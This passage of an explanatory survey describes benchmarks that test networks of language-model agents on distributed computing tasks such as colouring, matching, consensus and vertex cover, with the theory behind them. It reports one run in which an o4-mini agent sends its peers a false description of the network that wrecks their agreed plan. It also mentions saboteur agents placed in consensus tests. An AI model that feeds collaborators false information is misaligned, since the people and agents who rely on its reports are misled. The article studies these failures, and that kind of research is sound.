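# Testing networks of language-model agents on distributed computing tasks: how the benchmarks are built and what their scores show

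## The idea of the test and the computing theory behind it

Distributed computing is the study of problems that many machines must solve together, when each holds only part of the relevant information and none is in charge. Since 2025, several research groups have turned its textbook problems into tests for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. They place one copy of a model (an agent) on each node of a network. The agents exchange text messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of steps. Then each gives a final answer, and a short program checks whether the answers fit together. In a colouring task, for instance, every agent picks a group, and the network passes only if no two adjacent agents picked the same group.

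*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that several later designs extend or cite. It tests networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents on five problems. The strongest model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from spring 2025, solved 80 percent of instances on average. The researchers also ran the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents. It solved a smaller share of instances as the networks grew, and almost none at 100 agents.

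A network of 100 agents could fail a task because, for example, the agents never agreed on a method or had too few steps for their messages to cross the network. Researchers can check for the second cause in advance, since theory gives the number of steps a task needs when every machine reasons perfectly.

### Agents on a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. An agent network is a graph with one language-model agent on every node. Two agents are neighbours if an edge joins their nodes, and agents can send messages only to their neighbours.

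Suppose a network has five agents, P, Q, R, S and T, and five edges: P–Q, Q–R, Q–S, R–S and S–T. Q, R and S form a triangle, with P attached to Q and T attached to S. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, which is one for P and T, two for R, and three for Q and S. The maximum degree, written Δ, is 3. The distance between two agents is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter, D, is the largest such distance. Here D is also 3, because the shortest path from P to T runs through Q and S.

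The agents communicate in synchronous rounds. In each round, they all send their messages at once, then read what has arrived before the next round begins. If Q and S both announce "I take group 2" in the same round, neither can react until the next round. Messages also take longer to reach more distant agents. A question from P reaches T after three rounds, and the reply takes three more.

### The LOCAL and CONGEST models

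Theorists call the most permissive version of this setting the LOCAL model. It goes back to Linial (1992), who asked in *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* how far a network can get towards a global solution from locally available data. In every round, each node sends a message of any length to each neighbour, receives theirs, and computes. Rozhoň (2024), in *Invitation to Local Algorithms*, also gives the nodes unbounded computing power, so a node can solve any computable problem between two rounds. At the start, a node knows only the size of the network and either its own name or a string of random bits.

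The CONGEST model has the same rounds and graph as LOCAL but limits the size of each message. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) give the usual limit as O(log n) bits for a network of n nodes, which is enough for a constant number of node names. In a network of 100 agents, a name takes 7 bits. The limit matters when a lot of information has to cross only a few edges. In the five-agent example, T can learn about the other agents only through the edge S–T. S can describe the entire graph in one message under LOCAL, but under CONGEST it can describe only a few edges per round, so the number of rounds grows with the number of edges.

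AgentsNet follows the LOCAL model in letting agents send messages of any length. Its agents also know their neighbours' names from the start, an assumption theorists call KT₁. Under the alternative, KT₀, a node must ask for those names. *The Singular Optimality of Distributed Computation in LOCAL* (2024) points out that this adds one round.

The round complexity of an algorithm is the number of rounds it takes until every node has its output. It measures how long the nodes wait and ignores how much they send, which theorists count separately as message complexity. An algorithm can do well on one measure and badly on the other, which matters when every word sent costs money.

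### Symmetry breaking, and why colouring is fast

Suppose two agents, joined by a single edge, must elect one of themselves leader. They have no names, and they run the same deterministic program from the same starting state. In every round, both therefore send the same message, receive the same message and move to the same new state. In the end both answer "yes" or both answer "no", so they cannot elect a leader, however much computing power they have.

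Getting out of this deadlock is called symmetry breaking, and it requires names or randomness. If two agents have different names, the one whose name comes first in order leads. Without names, each agent can flip a coin repeatedly until their results differ. The chance that all of their first ten flips match is less than one in a thousand.

Language-model agents usually have both distinct names, which the experimenter assigns, and some randomness in their output, but they must still use them to break symmetry. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents have to colour themselves with two colours. An odd ring always has at least one clash, where two neighbours share a colour, so the aim is to get down to one. If all agents start with the same colour and each switches whenever it clashes, they all flip together for ever. Although every prompt contained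 the agent's number and the models ran with random sampling, GPT-4.1 Nano scored between 1 and 5 percent, where 100 means the best possible colouring throughout. In a small extra trial on the three-agent ring, GPT-5.1 wrote itself a textbook rule that the agent with the smallest number switches and the others keep their colour. The LoopBench agents see their neighbours' colours but exchange no messages, so the benchmark tests symmetry breaking separately from conversation.

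Once agents have names, the number of rounds needed for a colouring depends on how many colours are allowed. Rozhoň's opening example is a long ring of n agents. With two colours and an even number of agents, one agent's choice fixes everyone else's, and about n/4 rounds are unavoidable. With fewer rounds, no third agent can send information to two agents on opposite sides of the ring, and those two cannot tell whether the distance between them is odd or even. With a third colour, this lower bound no longer applies. In a method due to Cole and Vishkin, every agent writes its name in binary and compares it with the name of its clockwise neighbour. Its new name is the first position where the two differ, together with its own digit there. Neighbours still have different names, because two that recorded the same position must have recorded different digits.

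The names shrink quickly. A name of 16 binary digits becomes one of 32 values (16 positions, two possible digits each), then one of 10, then one of 8, then one of 6. Three more rounds remove the three surplus colours, one at a time, since an agent with two neighbours always finds a free colour among three. The agents in a ring of 65,536 can therefore choose their colours in about seven rounds, although opposite sides of the ring are 32,768 steps apart.

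The function log\* n, read "log star", describes this shrinking. It counts how many times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For 16 the sequence is 4, 2, 1, so log\* 16 = 3. For 65,536 it is 16, 4, 2, 1, so the value is 4, as it is for every size from 17 up to that point. Rozhoň stops counting at 2, which makes the values one lower. Linial proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. *Distributed Computing in the Asynchronous LOCAL model* (2019) gives the lower bound for colouring a ring with three colours as ½ log\* n rounds minus a constant, and Cole and Vishkin's method comes within a constant of that.

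For the five AgentsNet tasks, Grötschla and colleagues give growth rates of log\* n for colouring on graphs of bounded degree, log n for matching (pairing up neighbours) and vertex cover (choosing agents so that every edge has one at an end), and D, the graph's diameter, for leader election and consensus. These rates differ widely on a graph with millions of nodes. On 16 nodes, however, log\* n is 3, log₂ n is 4, and the diameter is a few steps, so the constant factors that the rates leave out matter more than the rates themselves. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect colouring to be the easiest task at benchmark sizes, and the scores do not follow the theoretical order: most models solved consensus, while most did badly on vertex cover, especially with 8 and 16 agents.

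### Full-information gathering

Agents can solve any task that has a solution by sending all the information they have to all their neighbours in each round. The table tracks how many of the five edges each agent has on record in the five-agent example.

| Agent | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 3 | 5 | 5 |
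| T | 1 | 3 | 5 |

P begins with the edge P–Q. In round 1, Q's list arrives and adds Q–R and Q–S. In round 2, Q passes on what it received from R and S, which completes P's map. P still lacks T's own record, including any private starting value, because that record takes three rounds to travel from T through S and Q to P. After round 3, which is round D, every agent has all the information.

The general argument is by induction. At the start, each agent has its own record, which is everything within distance 0. Suppose that after t rounds each agent has everything within distance t. In the next round, its neighbours send it everything they have. Anything at distance t + 1 from the agent is at distance t from one of its neighbours, so the agent now has everything within distance t + 1. After D rounds, each agent has the entire graph.

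Without sending any more messages, all agents then apply the same rule to the same map, and each reads off its own part of the result. For colouring, the rule could be to go through the agents in alphabetical order and give each the lowest-numbered group that none of its neighbours has yet. This puts P, R and T in group 1, Q in group 2 and S in group 3. For leader election, the rule could be to choose the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet. *Almost Global Problems in the LOCAL Model* (2018) states the general result that every problem in LOCAL can be solved in D rounds.

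The induction also shows that after t rounds an agent can have received information only from within distance t, so its answer can depend only on what lies within that distance. A benchmark that allows fewer than D rounds may therefore include tasks that no agent could solve reliably. With D rounds or more, a network's failure can't be due to too few rounds, at least in the LOCAL model. Grötschla and colleagues allow 2D + 1 rounds in their runs with up to 100 agents, about twice as many as gathering takes.

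### What the theory treats as free

Those standards are a problem for language-model agents because LOCAL counts only rounds, while a language model also uses limited resources to read each message, reason, and keep earlier messages in view. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists the same limits as reasons for building teams: a single agent has a bounded context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), limited memory, and a tendency to make mistakes.

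An agent that gathers the full map of its network has to read a lot of text. In some AgentsNet graphs no two edges cross, which limits a graph of n agents to 3n − 6 edges, or 42 for 16 agents and 294 for 100. If an agent has six neighbours and each sends the full map, it reads up to 252 edge descriptions per round in the 16-agent network and 1,764 in the 100-agent one. At roughly ten tokens per edge (a token is a word or part of one), that is about 2,500 and 17,600 tokens per round. For the main AgentsNet tests, Grötschla and colleagues used only models that accept more than 16,000 tokens, because message histories grow long even with 8 or 16 agents. Parsaee and colleagues had the same problem on their tiny rings, so they kept the runs short.

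Many current models can take in far more text than this, so on small graphs they are probably limited more by how well they use the text than by how much they can read. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split data among agents that could all communicate with one another and asked for a joint result, such as the largest number overall. On the simplest class of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, succeeded 62 percent of the time but scored 88 percent on a softer measure that accepts nearly correct answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents collected the information but failed to combine it. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the softer measure grades the answers and does not record what each agent had received.

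LOCAL does not count the computation each agent does, but some tasks require a lot of it. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask 16 agents to find the smallest possible vertex cover. In LOCAL this takes D rounds, like any other task. After gathering the information, however, an agent may have to search through up to 65,536 subsets of the agents, which ordinary code can do far faster than a model that reasons in prose.

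In LOCAL, every node also runs the same program. In most of these tests, the agents have no shared program and must use some of their limited rounds to agree on a method. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) let every agent message every other, so distance was not an obstacle (D is 1). Each agent started with a number, and all of them had to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. With a common rule, they could have done this in two rounds by announcing their numbers and then switching to the lowest. Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without saboteurs ended in such an agreement. The models were small (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which reached agreement in 15.8 and 67.4 percent of runs), so the figure is a poor guide to what stronger models can do. It does show that agents can fail to agree even when they have many more rounds than they need.

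### From AgentsNet to the studies of 2026

Researchers had people play colouring games of this sort as early as 2006. The tests for language models begin with AgentsNet, which Grötschla and colleagues posted as a preprint on 11 July 2025. The preprint's record shows only one version. A week later they presented the work as a poster at *Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The workshop keeps no archival proceedings (MAS 2025, 2025), so the poster is not a conference publication. Rachmut and colleagues still cited the preprint in September 2026, which suggests that no later publication had replaced it.

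- July 2025: AgentsNet sets five classic tasks on three families of graphs, with free-text messages between neighbours.
- December 2025: Parsaee and colleagues reduce the problem to symmetry breaking on odd rings.
- February 2026: *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reuses the AgentsNet tasks to compare sequential, hierarchical and centralised structures.
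- March 2026: Berdoz and colleagues give agents starting values, demand that the agreed value be one of them, and add saboteurs.
- March 2026: Liu and colleagues divide data among 2 to 100 agents, compare three channels, and run a single agent on the full data as a control.
- March 2026: Mieczkowski and colleagues test predictions from distributed computing on teams of one to five coding agents.
- June 2026: *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) wraps language-model agents in classical consensus algorithms, which restores agreement on networks where everyone is connected to everyone.
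- September 2026: Rachmut and colleagues build on the AgentsNet code, supply agents with pieces of a known algorithm, add harder tasks, and run the algorithm itself as ordinary code for comparison.
- November 2026: Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, show every agent the whole graph and test only whether messages reach the right recipient and return, against a known minimum number of model calls.

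## Running one instance: prompts, messages and final answers

An AgentsNet instance consists of a graph, one of the five tasks and a limit T on the number of rounds. The program that runs it opens a separate conversation with the language model for the agent at each node. An agent learns about the rest of the network only through text that the program copies from one conversation into another.

### The system prompt

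Each conversation begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before anything else. Grötschla and colleagues use one template for all agents and fill in the blanks. It contains:

- the number of agents in the network;
- the agent's own name and the names of its neighbours, all ordinary first names such as Emma or Douglas;
- the number of rounds, and the rule that all agents write at the same time and see one another's messages only in the next round;
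- the format for messages;
- the task, and the kind of answer the agent will have to give at the end.

The prompt leaves out the diameter and every edge except the agent's own, so an agent that needs a map of the network has to ask for it. In the colouring task, the prompt reveals the maximum degree, Δ, because it gives the number of available groups, which is Δ + 1. It suggests no method, so each agent decides for itself what to share and request.

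The prompts describe the tasks in everyday words. In the colouring task, the agents must split into groups so that no two neighbours are in the same group, and the prompt never mentions colours. For vertex cover, the agents must choose coordinators so that whenever two agents communicate, at least one of them is a coordinator, and every coordinator must have a neighbour who is not one. The second condition keeps the cover minimal, because a coordinator whose neighbours were all coordinators could be removed from the cover and every edge would still have a coordinator at one end. A model has to recognise the textbook problem before it can use an algorithm it knows for it. Parsaee and colleagues remove that step in LoopBench by telling each agent that it is a node in a graph colouring problem.

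### From the first message to the final answer

The procedure has three steps.

1. Each agent reads its system prompt and writes a first batch of messages, one for each neighbour it wants to address.
2. The program delivers the messages. Each agent reads what has arrived and writes its next batch. This repeats until every agent has written T batches.
3. The program puts the final question to each agent, and each agent answers it.

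An agent writes each batch of messages as one JSON object. JSON is a plain-text format for labelled data. Here, each label is a neighbour's name and each value is the message for that neighbour. In the five-agent example, R could send `{"Q": "I take group 1.", "S": "Which group do you want?"}`. An agent may leave out any neighbour it has no message for. The program can prompt the model to reason step by step before it writes the JSON, and neighbours do not see this reasoning.

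The final question allows only a few answers: a group number for colouring, 0 or 1 for consensus, "Yes" or "No" for leader election and vertex cover, and a neighbour's name or "None" for matching. Each agent writes its choice after a fixed heading, so ordinary code can check the combined answers without a person or second model having to interpret them.

Each agent needs one model call in each of the T rounds and one for its final answer, so a network of n agents needs n(T + 1) calls. For colouring, matching and vertex cover, Grötschla and colleagues allow 4 rounds with 4 agents, 5 with 8 agents and 6 with 16 agents, so a run takes 20, 48 or 112 calls. Running these three tasks once on nine graphs of each size takes 4,860 calls before any retries. The number of edges doesn't change this count, because an agent produces the messages to all its neighbours in a single call, but it does affect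 how much text each call involves.

Anyone who runs the code can change the round budget. The instructions published with Grötschla and colleagues' code include an example command that runs colouring on twelve 16-agent graphs for 8 rounds, but the published scores come from 6-round runs. Someone who copies the command therefore pays for 1,728 calls and gets a score for an easier test than the published one.

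It is unclear whether agents receive the last round of messages before giving their final answers. The published pseudocode has no receiving step between the last batch of messages and the final question, so agents send T batches but receive only T − 1. If the program worked this way, the last round would be useless. However, in a published transcript, two agents change their answers because of a message from the last round. The code's instructions do not cover this point. Anyone who reuses the code can check by running two agents for one round, with one agent sending a password that the other must repeat in its final answer.

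### A run that one message spoiled

The transcript comes from a run in which four copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, named Douglas, Stephen, Jeremy and Danielle, had to find a vertex cover. Each agent was a neighbour of all the others, which makes six edges. Any three agents form a correct set of coordinators. Two are too few because the edge between the other two agents has no coordinator, and four are too many because no coordinator has a neighbour outside the group.

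After three of the four rounds, Douglas, Stephen and Danielle had worked out that everyone was joined to everyone, and had agreed on three coordinators, leaving out Danielle. In the last round, Jeremy told all three that the graph was a star, with Jeremy in the centre and no edges among the others, and proposed to be the only coordinator. A single coordinator would be right for a star, but Jeremy's description of the graph contradicted the messages Jeremy had just received.

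| Agent | Answer under the agreed plan | Graph assumed at the end | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Yes | Star | No |
| Stephen | Yes | Star | No |
| Jeremy | Yes | Star | Yes |
| Danielle | No | Everyone joined to everyone | No |

Jeremy was the only coordinator and covered just three of the six edges, so the run failed. Danielle had noticed the contradiction and trusted the two agents who agreed with each other, but had no round left to warn them. A different answer from Danielle would not have saved the run, because the edge between Douglas and Stephen would still have had no coordinator.

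Douglas and Stephen could have rejected Jeremy's claim without a warning, because each had a system prompt that listed three neighbours and an outer agent in a star has only one. They failed to use this information. A fifth round would have taken four more calls and shown whether Danielle's objection could bring them back to the plan. Grötschla and colleagues picked this single example to illustrate a kind of failure, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

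### Other ways for agents to communicate

Sending each neighbour a separate message suits tasks in which an agent must treat its neighbours differently. In matching, for example, an agent can offer to pair up with one neighbour and turn down another in the same round. The drawback is that each agent may read different text, so agents can easily end up with different ideas of what the group has decided.

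| Benchmark | What an agent passes on | Who can see it | What the agent sees of the past | When the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentsNet | A separate text for each neighbour | That neighbour | Its whole conversation | At the final question, after T rounds |
| A2A-Sim | One number and a short reason | Every agent | A summary of the previous round and its own notes | When two thirds vote to stop |
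| LoopBench | Its current colour | Its two neighbours | All colours so far and its own notes | At every step |
| Silo-Bench | Direct mail, broadcasts or shared files | One chosen agent, or all | Its accumulated messages or the shared files | When the agent submits an answer |

Berdoz and colleagues built the simulator A2A-Sim for *Can AI Agents Agree?*, and it makes two model calls per agent in each round. In the first call, the agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, gives a public reason of two to four sentences and writes a private note. All agents receive the number and the reason. In the second call, the agent looks at all the proposals and votes to stop or continue. The proposed numbers when the vote to stop succeeds are the result, so there is no separate final question. A 16-agent run that reaches the 50-round limit takes 1,600 calls, compared with 112 for a 16-agent colouring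 run in AgentsNet.

Broadcasting makes proposals easy to compare because all agents work from the same list. It also prevents private deals and stops a saboteur from sending different numbers to different agents. The short memory, however, makes it hard to keep track of which numbers are still allowed. The agents must settle on a number that one of them started with, and each starting number is private until its owner proposes or mentions it. When the owner moves to another number, the next round's summary no longer lists the old one, so an agent has to rely on its private notes, which the prompt limits to one or two sentences per round.

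In LoopBench, where agents send no messages, the program shows each agent its neighbours' current and past colours, its own clashes, and statistics on how well each colour has worked. Agents therefore cannot give one another false information, as Jeremy did, or propose a common method. With two colours, an agent's choice conveys at most one bit per step, or 15 bits in a run of 15 steps. Each agent also writes private notes, which the program adds to its next prompt so that it can carry a plan between steps. If the ring escapes from an endless loop of colour switching, the agents have found the way out individually.

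In Silo-Bench, where every agent can reach every other, Liu and colleagues compare three channels:

- With direct mail, an agent has to decide whom to write to. This keeps the amount of reading down if the agents choose well, but information can get stuck with an agent that nobody asks.
- With broadcasts, agents need no addresses. In a network of 100, however, one broadcast from each agent gives everyone 99 messages to read.
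- With shared files, an agent can leave information for whoever needs it later, but the others have to go and look for it. If two agents write to the same file, the later version replaces the earlier one.

Liu and colleagues are ambiguous about when agents can see a new shared file. They specify that agents see it at the start of the next round, but also that a write is immediately visible to later reads. Under the second rule, an agent whose call runs late could use information that the others do not have yet.

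No channel was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 40 percent with broadcasts and 39 percent with direct mail, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had 14 and 20 percent. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the one-point gap means little. The six-point gap is also hard to interpret. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) discusses an objection to many such comparisons, that a difference in results may come from the information agents receive rather than from how well they coordinate. Silo-Bench agents start with the same data under every channel, but broadcasts give each agent more text to read. A model may do worse with broadcasts because it coordinates badly through them or because it handles long inputs badly. A designer could separate these explanations by rerunning the direct-mail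 condition with enough irrelevant text to make the inputs as long as under broadcasting.

### How the conversation grows

In AgentsNet, the whole conversation so far goes back into the model at every call. Suppose an agent has d neighbours, every message is w tokens long, the agent writes c tokens of reasoning per round, and its system prompt takes s tokens. Each round adds dw tokens of incoming messages, dw of outgoing messages and c of reasoning. If the program keeps all of this, the conversation after T rounds has a length of

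s + T(2dw + c).

If each message is 100 tokens and each agent writes 300 tokens of reasoning per round, an agent with six neighbours adds 1,500 tokens per round and has 9,000 after six rounds, plus the system prompt. An agent connected to all 15 others in a 16-agent network adds 3,300 per round and reaches 19,800, which is more than the 16,000-token minimum for models in the main tests. The best-connected agents reach the limit first, and most information often has to pass through them.

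The total amount of text the model reads grows faster, because each call includes everything from the earlier ones. Over T + 1 calls it comes to

(T + 1)s + (2dw + c) · T(T + 1)/2.

Not counting the system prompt, the agent with six neighbours reads 31,500 tokens in a run of six rounds and 117,000, nearly four times as many, in a run of twelve. These figures assume messages of constant length, but agents that pass on everything they have received write longer messages every round, at least until they have the full map.

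LoopBench has the same quadratic growth, because its prompts repeat the full history of colours. Berdoz and colleagues avoid it with their summary, which gets longer with the number of agents but not with the number of rounds. A context window of 8,192 tokens is enough for their models. In Silo-Bench, the agents largely determine the length. Messages took up about 8,500 tokens per DeepSeek-V3.1 agent on average, but 98,432 in the worst case, or three quarters of the window. Liu and colleagues attribute such extremes to repeated broadcasts, long runs that never converged, and agents that pasted their entire message history into new messages.

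### Format errors

Smaller models in AgentsNet sometimes wrote invalid JSON. The program then sent the failed reply back to the model with a prompt to try again. This keeps a network from failing a colouring task because of a missing bracket, but each retry requires another model call and leaves the failed attempt in the conversation. Models needed at most one retry for the final answer.

Retries do not catch a reply that leaves out a neighbour by mistake. Such a reply is still valid, since an agent may choose not to write to a neighbour, and the neighbour cannot tell the mistake from deliberate silence. Grötschla and colleagues describe their JSON parsing as error-prone and suggest replacing it with structured output, a setting that restricts a model to text that fits a given template. Parsaee and colleagues use this setting, so a LoopBench agent can return only a permitted colour and a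 strategy note.

Structured output guarantees a message's format but not its content. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that agents writing to each other in ordinary language cannot rely on getting messages in the expected form. An agent that asks for a list of edges may receive a paragraph of prose. Extracting the edges from that paragraph is part of what these benchmarks test, whereas producing valid JSON is mostly incidental. A designer can separate the two skills by enforcing the template and reporting how many retries each model needed.

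Silo-Bench also requires each agent to submit its answer through a special command. If an agent has not done so after 100 rounds, its answer counts as wrong, even if it had worked out the right one. An agent that submits early receives no further messages and takes no further turns, so it cannot correct its answer or help the others.

### Prompt wording

Berdoz and colleagues measured the effect of prompt wording by running groups without saboteurs under two prompts, one of which warned that saboteurs might be present. Networks of Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in 59.1 percent of runs with the warning and 75.4 percent without it. They also took half as long without the warning. The gap in agreement rates is large enough to reverse the ranking of two models tested with different prompts.

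Berdoz and colleagues suggest that mentioning saboteurs makes agreement harder, but the prompt without that warning also calls the game cooperative and urges agents to trust one another. A third prompt with neither the warning nor the encouragement would show how much each contributes.

A prompt's wording can also give agents a different goal from the one the benchmark scores. The LoopBench system prompt tells agents to find a colouring in which no neighbours share a colour, although an odd ring always has at least one clash. When only one clash is left, the two agents in it are still under instructions to remove it. If both follow them by switching in the same step, the ring goes from one clash to three and the network loses points. In A2A-Sim, the prompt for honest agents defines winning as stopping with the same number. The requirement that this number be some agent's starting value appears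 only indirectly, in a remark that any agent's initial value is valid and in the question before each vote. Agents that agreed on a new compromise number would therefore have met the stated goal and still failed. This mismatch probably had little effect on the scores, since most failed runs ended without any agreement.

### Names and network size

Whether agents can solve a task can depend on what they know at the start. Israeli, McCubbins and colleagues (2010) consider synchronous networks in which nodes have no distinct names, do not know how many nodes there are, and all run the same protocol. No protocol can colour such a network and then stop, even if nodes can make random choices. AgentsNet gives agents unique names and tells them the size of the network, and it also sets when they stop.

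Knowing the number of agents, n, is still useful. An agent gathering a map of the network can check whether it is complete by counting the agents on it and comparing the total with n. With unique names, it could instead check that every name on the map comes with its own list of neighbours, but that takes more bookkeeping for a model that works in prose. The count matters more in Silo-Bench, where agents choose when to submit, because an agent that knows there are 100 agents can tell that 28 reports are not enough.

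Numbered names tell agents more than names that are merely unique. Silo-Bench agents know that their numbers run from 0 to N − 1, so they can all single out agent 0 before sending any messages. When 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents had to find the largest number in their combined data, they sent nearly all their messages to agent 0. Liu and colleagues describe this as a leader emerging spontaneously, but the agents probably settled on agent 0 largely because of the numbering. AgentsNet agents start with only their neighbours' first names, and it can take D rounds for everyone to learn whose name comes first in the alphabet. Replacing the numbers in Silo-Bench with random names, and giving each agent only its own, would show whether a leader still emerges.

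## Choosing tasks in which neighbours must avoid conflicts

Colouring, matching and vertex cover are the AgentsNet tasks in which each agent can check its part of the answer against its neighbours' parts. If no agent finds a fault, the whole network passes. The agents never need to make a single network-wide decision, so a designer can use these tasks to test whether agents avoid conflicts with their neighbours.

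### The three tasks

A colouring gives every agent one of a fixed number of colours so that no two neighbours have the same colour. The standard version allows Δ + 1 colours, one more than the maximum degree. In the five-agent example, with edges P–Q, Q–R, Q–S, R–S and S–T, Δ is 3, so the agents can use up to four colours. The solution given earlier puts P, R and T in one group and Q and S each in their own, so it needs only three.

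Agents can always find such a colouring with a greedy pass. They take turns in any order, and each picks a colour that none of its neighbours has taken. An agent's neighbours can block at most Δ colours, so at least one of the Δ + 1 is still free. With only three colours in the example, the greedy pass can fail. If P takes 1, R takes 2 and S takes 3, Q has no colour left, although it would have had one if P had chosen differently.

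The greedy argument relies on neighbours choosing at different times. If Q and R choose in the same round, both may see that colour 1 is free and take it. Most of the difficulty for agents that act simultaneously is in deciding who chooses first, since finding a free colour is easy.

A matching pairs up neighbours so that each agent has at most one partner. It is maximal if no two unpaired agents are neighbours, because such agents could still form a pair. In the example, P–Q and R–S form a maximal matching. T stays unpaired because S, its only neighbour, has a partner. The single pair Q–S is also a maximal matching, since P, R and T are not neighbours of one another. It has fewer pairs than the first but is equally correct, because the task does not require the largest possible number of pairs.

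A vertex cover is a set of agents that includes at least one end of every edge. It is minimal if removing any member would leave some edge uncovered. Q and S form a minimal vertex cover of the example, because removing Q would leave P–Q uncovered and removing S would leave S–T uncovered. P, R and S form another, which is larger, but each of its members is still necessary.

Vertex cover is closely related to a problem that theorists have studied more. An independent set is a set of agents that includes no two neighbours, and it is maximal if every agent outside it has a neighbour inside. The agents outside a maximal independent set always form a minimal vertex cover, for two reasons:

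- No edge has both ends in the independent set, so every edge has at least one end outside it. The outside agents therefore cover every edge.
- Every outside agent has a neighbour in the independent set. If that agent left the cover, the edge between the two would have no end in the cover, so the agent is necessary.

In the example, P, R and T form a maximal independent set, which leaves agents Q and S. Q and T form another, which leaves P, R and S. The argument also works in reverse, so any algorithm for either problem solves the other without extra rounds.

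### Luby's algorithm

A greedy pass also finds a maximal independent set: go through the agents in any order and select each one that has no selected neighbour yet. One agent at a time, however, this takes 16 turns in a 16-agent network. In the mid-1980s Luby, and also Alon, Babai and Itai, found randomised methods that let many agents decide at once. Rozhoň describes a simple version of Luby's algorithm, which agents can carry out by repeating these steps:

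1. Every undecided agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends it to its neighbours.
2. An agent whose number is larger than all the numbers it receives joins the independent set and tells its neighbours.
3. Every neighbour of a new member stays out of the set for good. Agents that have decided send no more numbers.

One pass takes two rounds of messages. Suppose in the example P draws 0.3, Q 0.6, R 0.8, S 0.5 and T 0.4. Only R has a larger number than all its neighbours, so R joins and its neighbours, Q and S, stay out. In the next pass, P and T receive no numbers because their only neighbours have already decided, so both join. The set is P, R and T, and the corresponding vertex cover is Q and S.

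Two neighbours can never join in the same pass, since their numbers cannot both be the larger one. The algorithm is fast because each pass removes, on average, at least half of the edges between undecided agents. To see this, write d(v) for the number of undecided neighbours of agent v, and take an edge between v and w. Together, v, w and their undecided neighbours number at most d(v) + d(w) agents. The chance that v has the largest number among them is therefore at least 1/(d(v) + d(w)). If it does, v joins, w stays out, and all d(w) edges at w disappear. The same reasoning applies with v and w swapped. The expected number of edges removed in these two ways is at least

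(d(w) + d(v)) / (d(v) + d(w)) = 1.

Adding this up over all m edges gives at least m. At most one neighbour can remove w in this way, so the sum includes each edge at most twice, once for each end. So at least m/2 edges disappear on average.

A graph of n agents has fewer than n²/2 edges, so after about 2 log₂ n passes the expected number of edges left is below one. A few more passes make it very unlikely that any remain. This gives the bound of O(log n) rounds "with high probability", meaning the chance of needing more shrinks quickly as the network grows.

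The same idea works for the other two tasks. For matching, one of the two agents on each edge draws a random number for it, and the edge enters the matching if its number is larger than those of all edges it shares an agent with. For colouring, an agent picks a free colour once its number is larger than those of all its undecided neighbours. Rachmut and colleagues programmed rules of this family as ordinary code, and the programs solved all three tasks on each of 15 graphs with 16 agents. The unguided language-model agents, given the same number of rounds, did not solve all three tasks on every graph.

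### Two different round bounds in AgentsNet

For matching and vertex cover, Grötschla and colleagues give a bound of O(log\* n) rounds in their main text and O(log n) in their appendix. The appendix's bound is correct for graphs in general. *An Improved Distributed Algorithm for Maximal Independent Set* (2015) recounts that the algorithms from the 1980s finish in O(log n) rounds on any graph.

The bound in the main text holds only if the maximum degree, Δ, stays fixed as the number of agents, n, grows. *Lower bounds for maximal matchings and maximal independent sets* (Balliu, Brandt and colleagues, 2019) gives the full expression as O(Δ + log\* n) and proves that removing the dependence on Δ would worsen the dependence on n. Grötschla and colleagues state this condition for colouring but omit it for the other two tasks. The condition fails for one of their three graph families, which contains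 hubs (agents with far more neighbours than the rest) that gain neighbours as the network grows.

Recent proofs rule out O(log\* n) for general graphs. In *Round Elimination via Self-Reduction* (2025), Khoury and Schild showed that maximal matching and maximal independent set can require on the order of √(log n) rounds. They raised the bound for maximal independent set to log n / log log n in *No Truly Sublogarithmic-Round Algorithm for Distributed MIS in the LOCAL Model* (October 2026), which makes the 40-year-old algorithms nearly optimal. By the equivalence above, the new bound also applies to minimal vertex cover. It is a worst-case bound, and *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026) points out that it applies to specially constructed graphs. Colouring is easier in this respect. *Breaking Barriers for Distributed MIS by Faster Degree Reduction* (2025) notes that Harris, Schneider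 and Su found a randomised colouring algorithm that needs fewer than order log n rounds.

The choice between the two bounds matters little at 16 agents, but at 1,000 agents log\* n is 4 and log₂ n is about 10. A designer who relied on the main text would conclude that a round budget suitable for 16 agents needs hardly any increase for 1,000. The main AgentsNet runs use budgets of 4, 5 and 6 rounds, which equal log₂ n + 2 and so happen to follow the appendix.

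### Definition, prompt and checker

A task exists in at least three forms: the definition that readers see, the prompt that the agents get, and the program that marks the answers. The same answers should count as correct under all three.

| Task | Definition | Prompt | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Neighbours have different colours, from a choice of Δ + 1 | Pick one of Δ + 1 groups, different from all your neighbours' groups | Every edge joins two different groups |
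| Matching | Each agent has at most one partner, and no two unpaired agents are neighbours | Name a neighbour who also names you, or "None" if all your neighbours have partners | Partners name each other and are neighbours, and no two neighbours both answer "None" |
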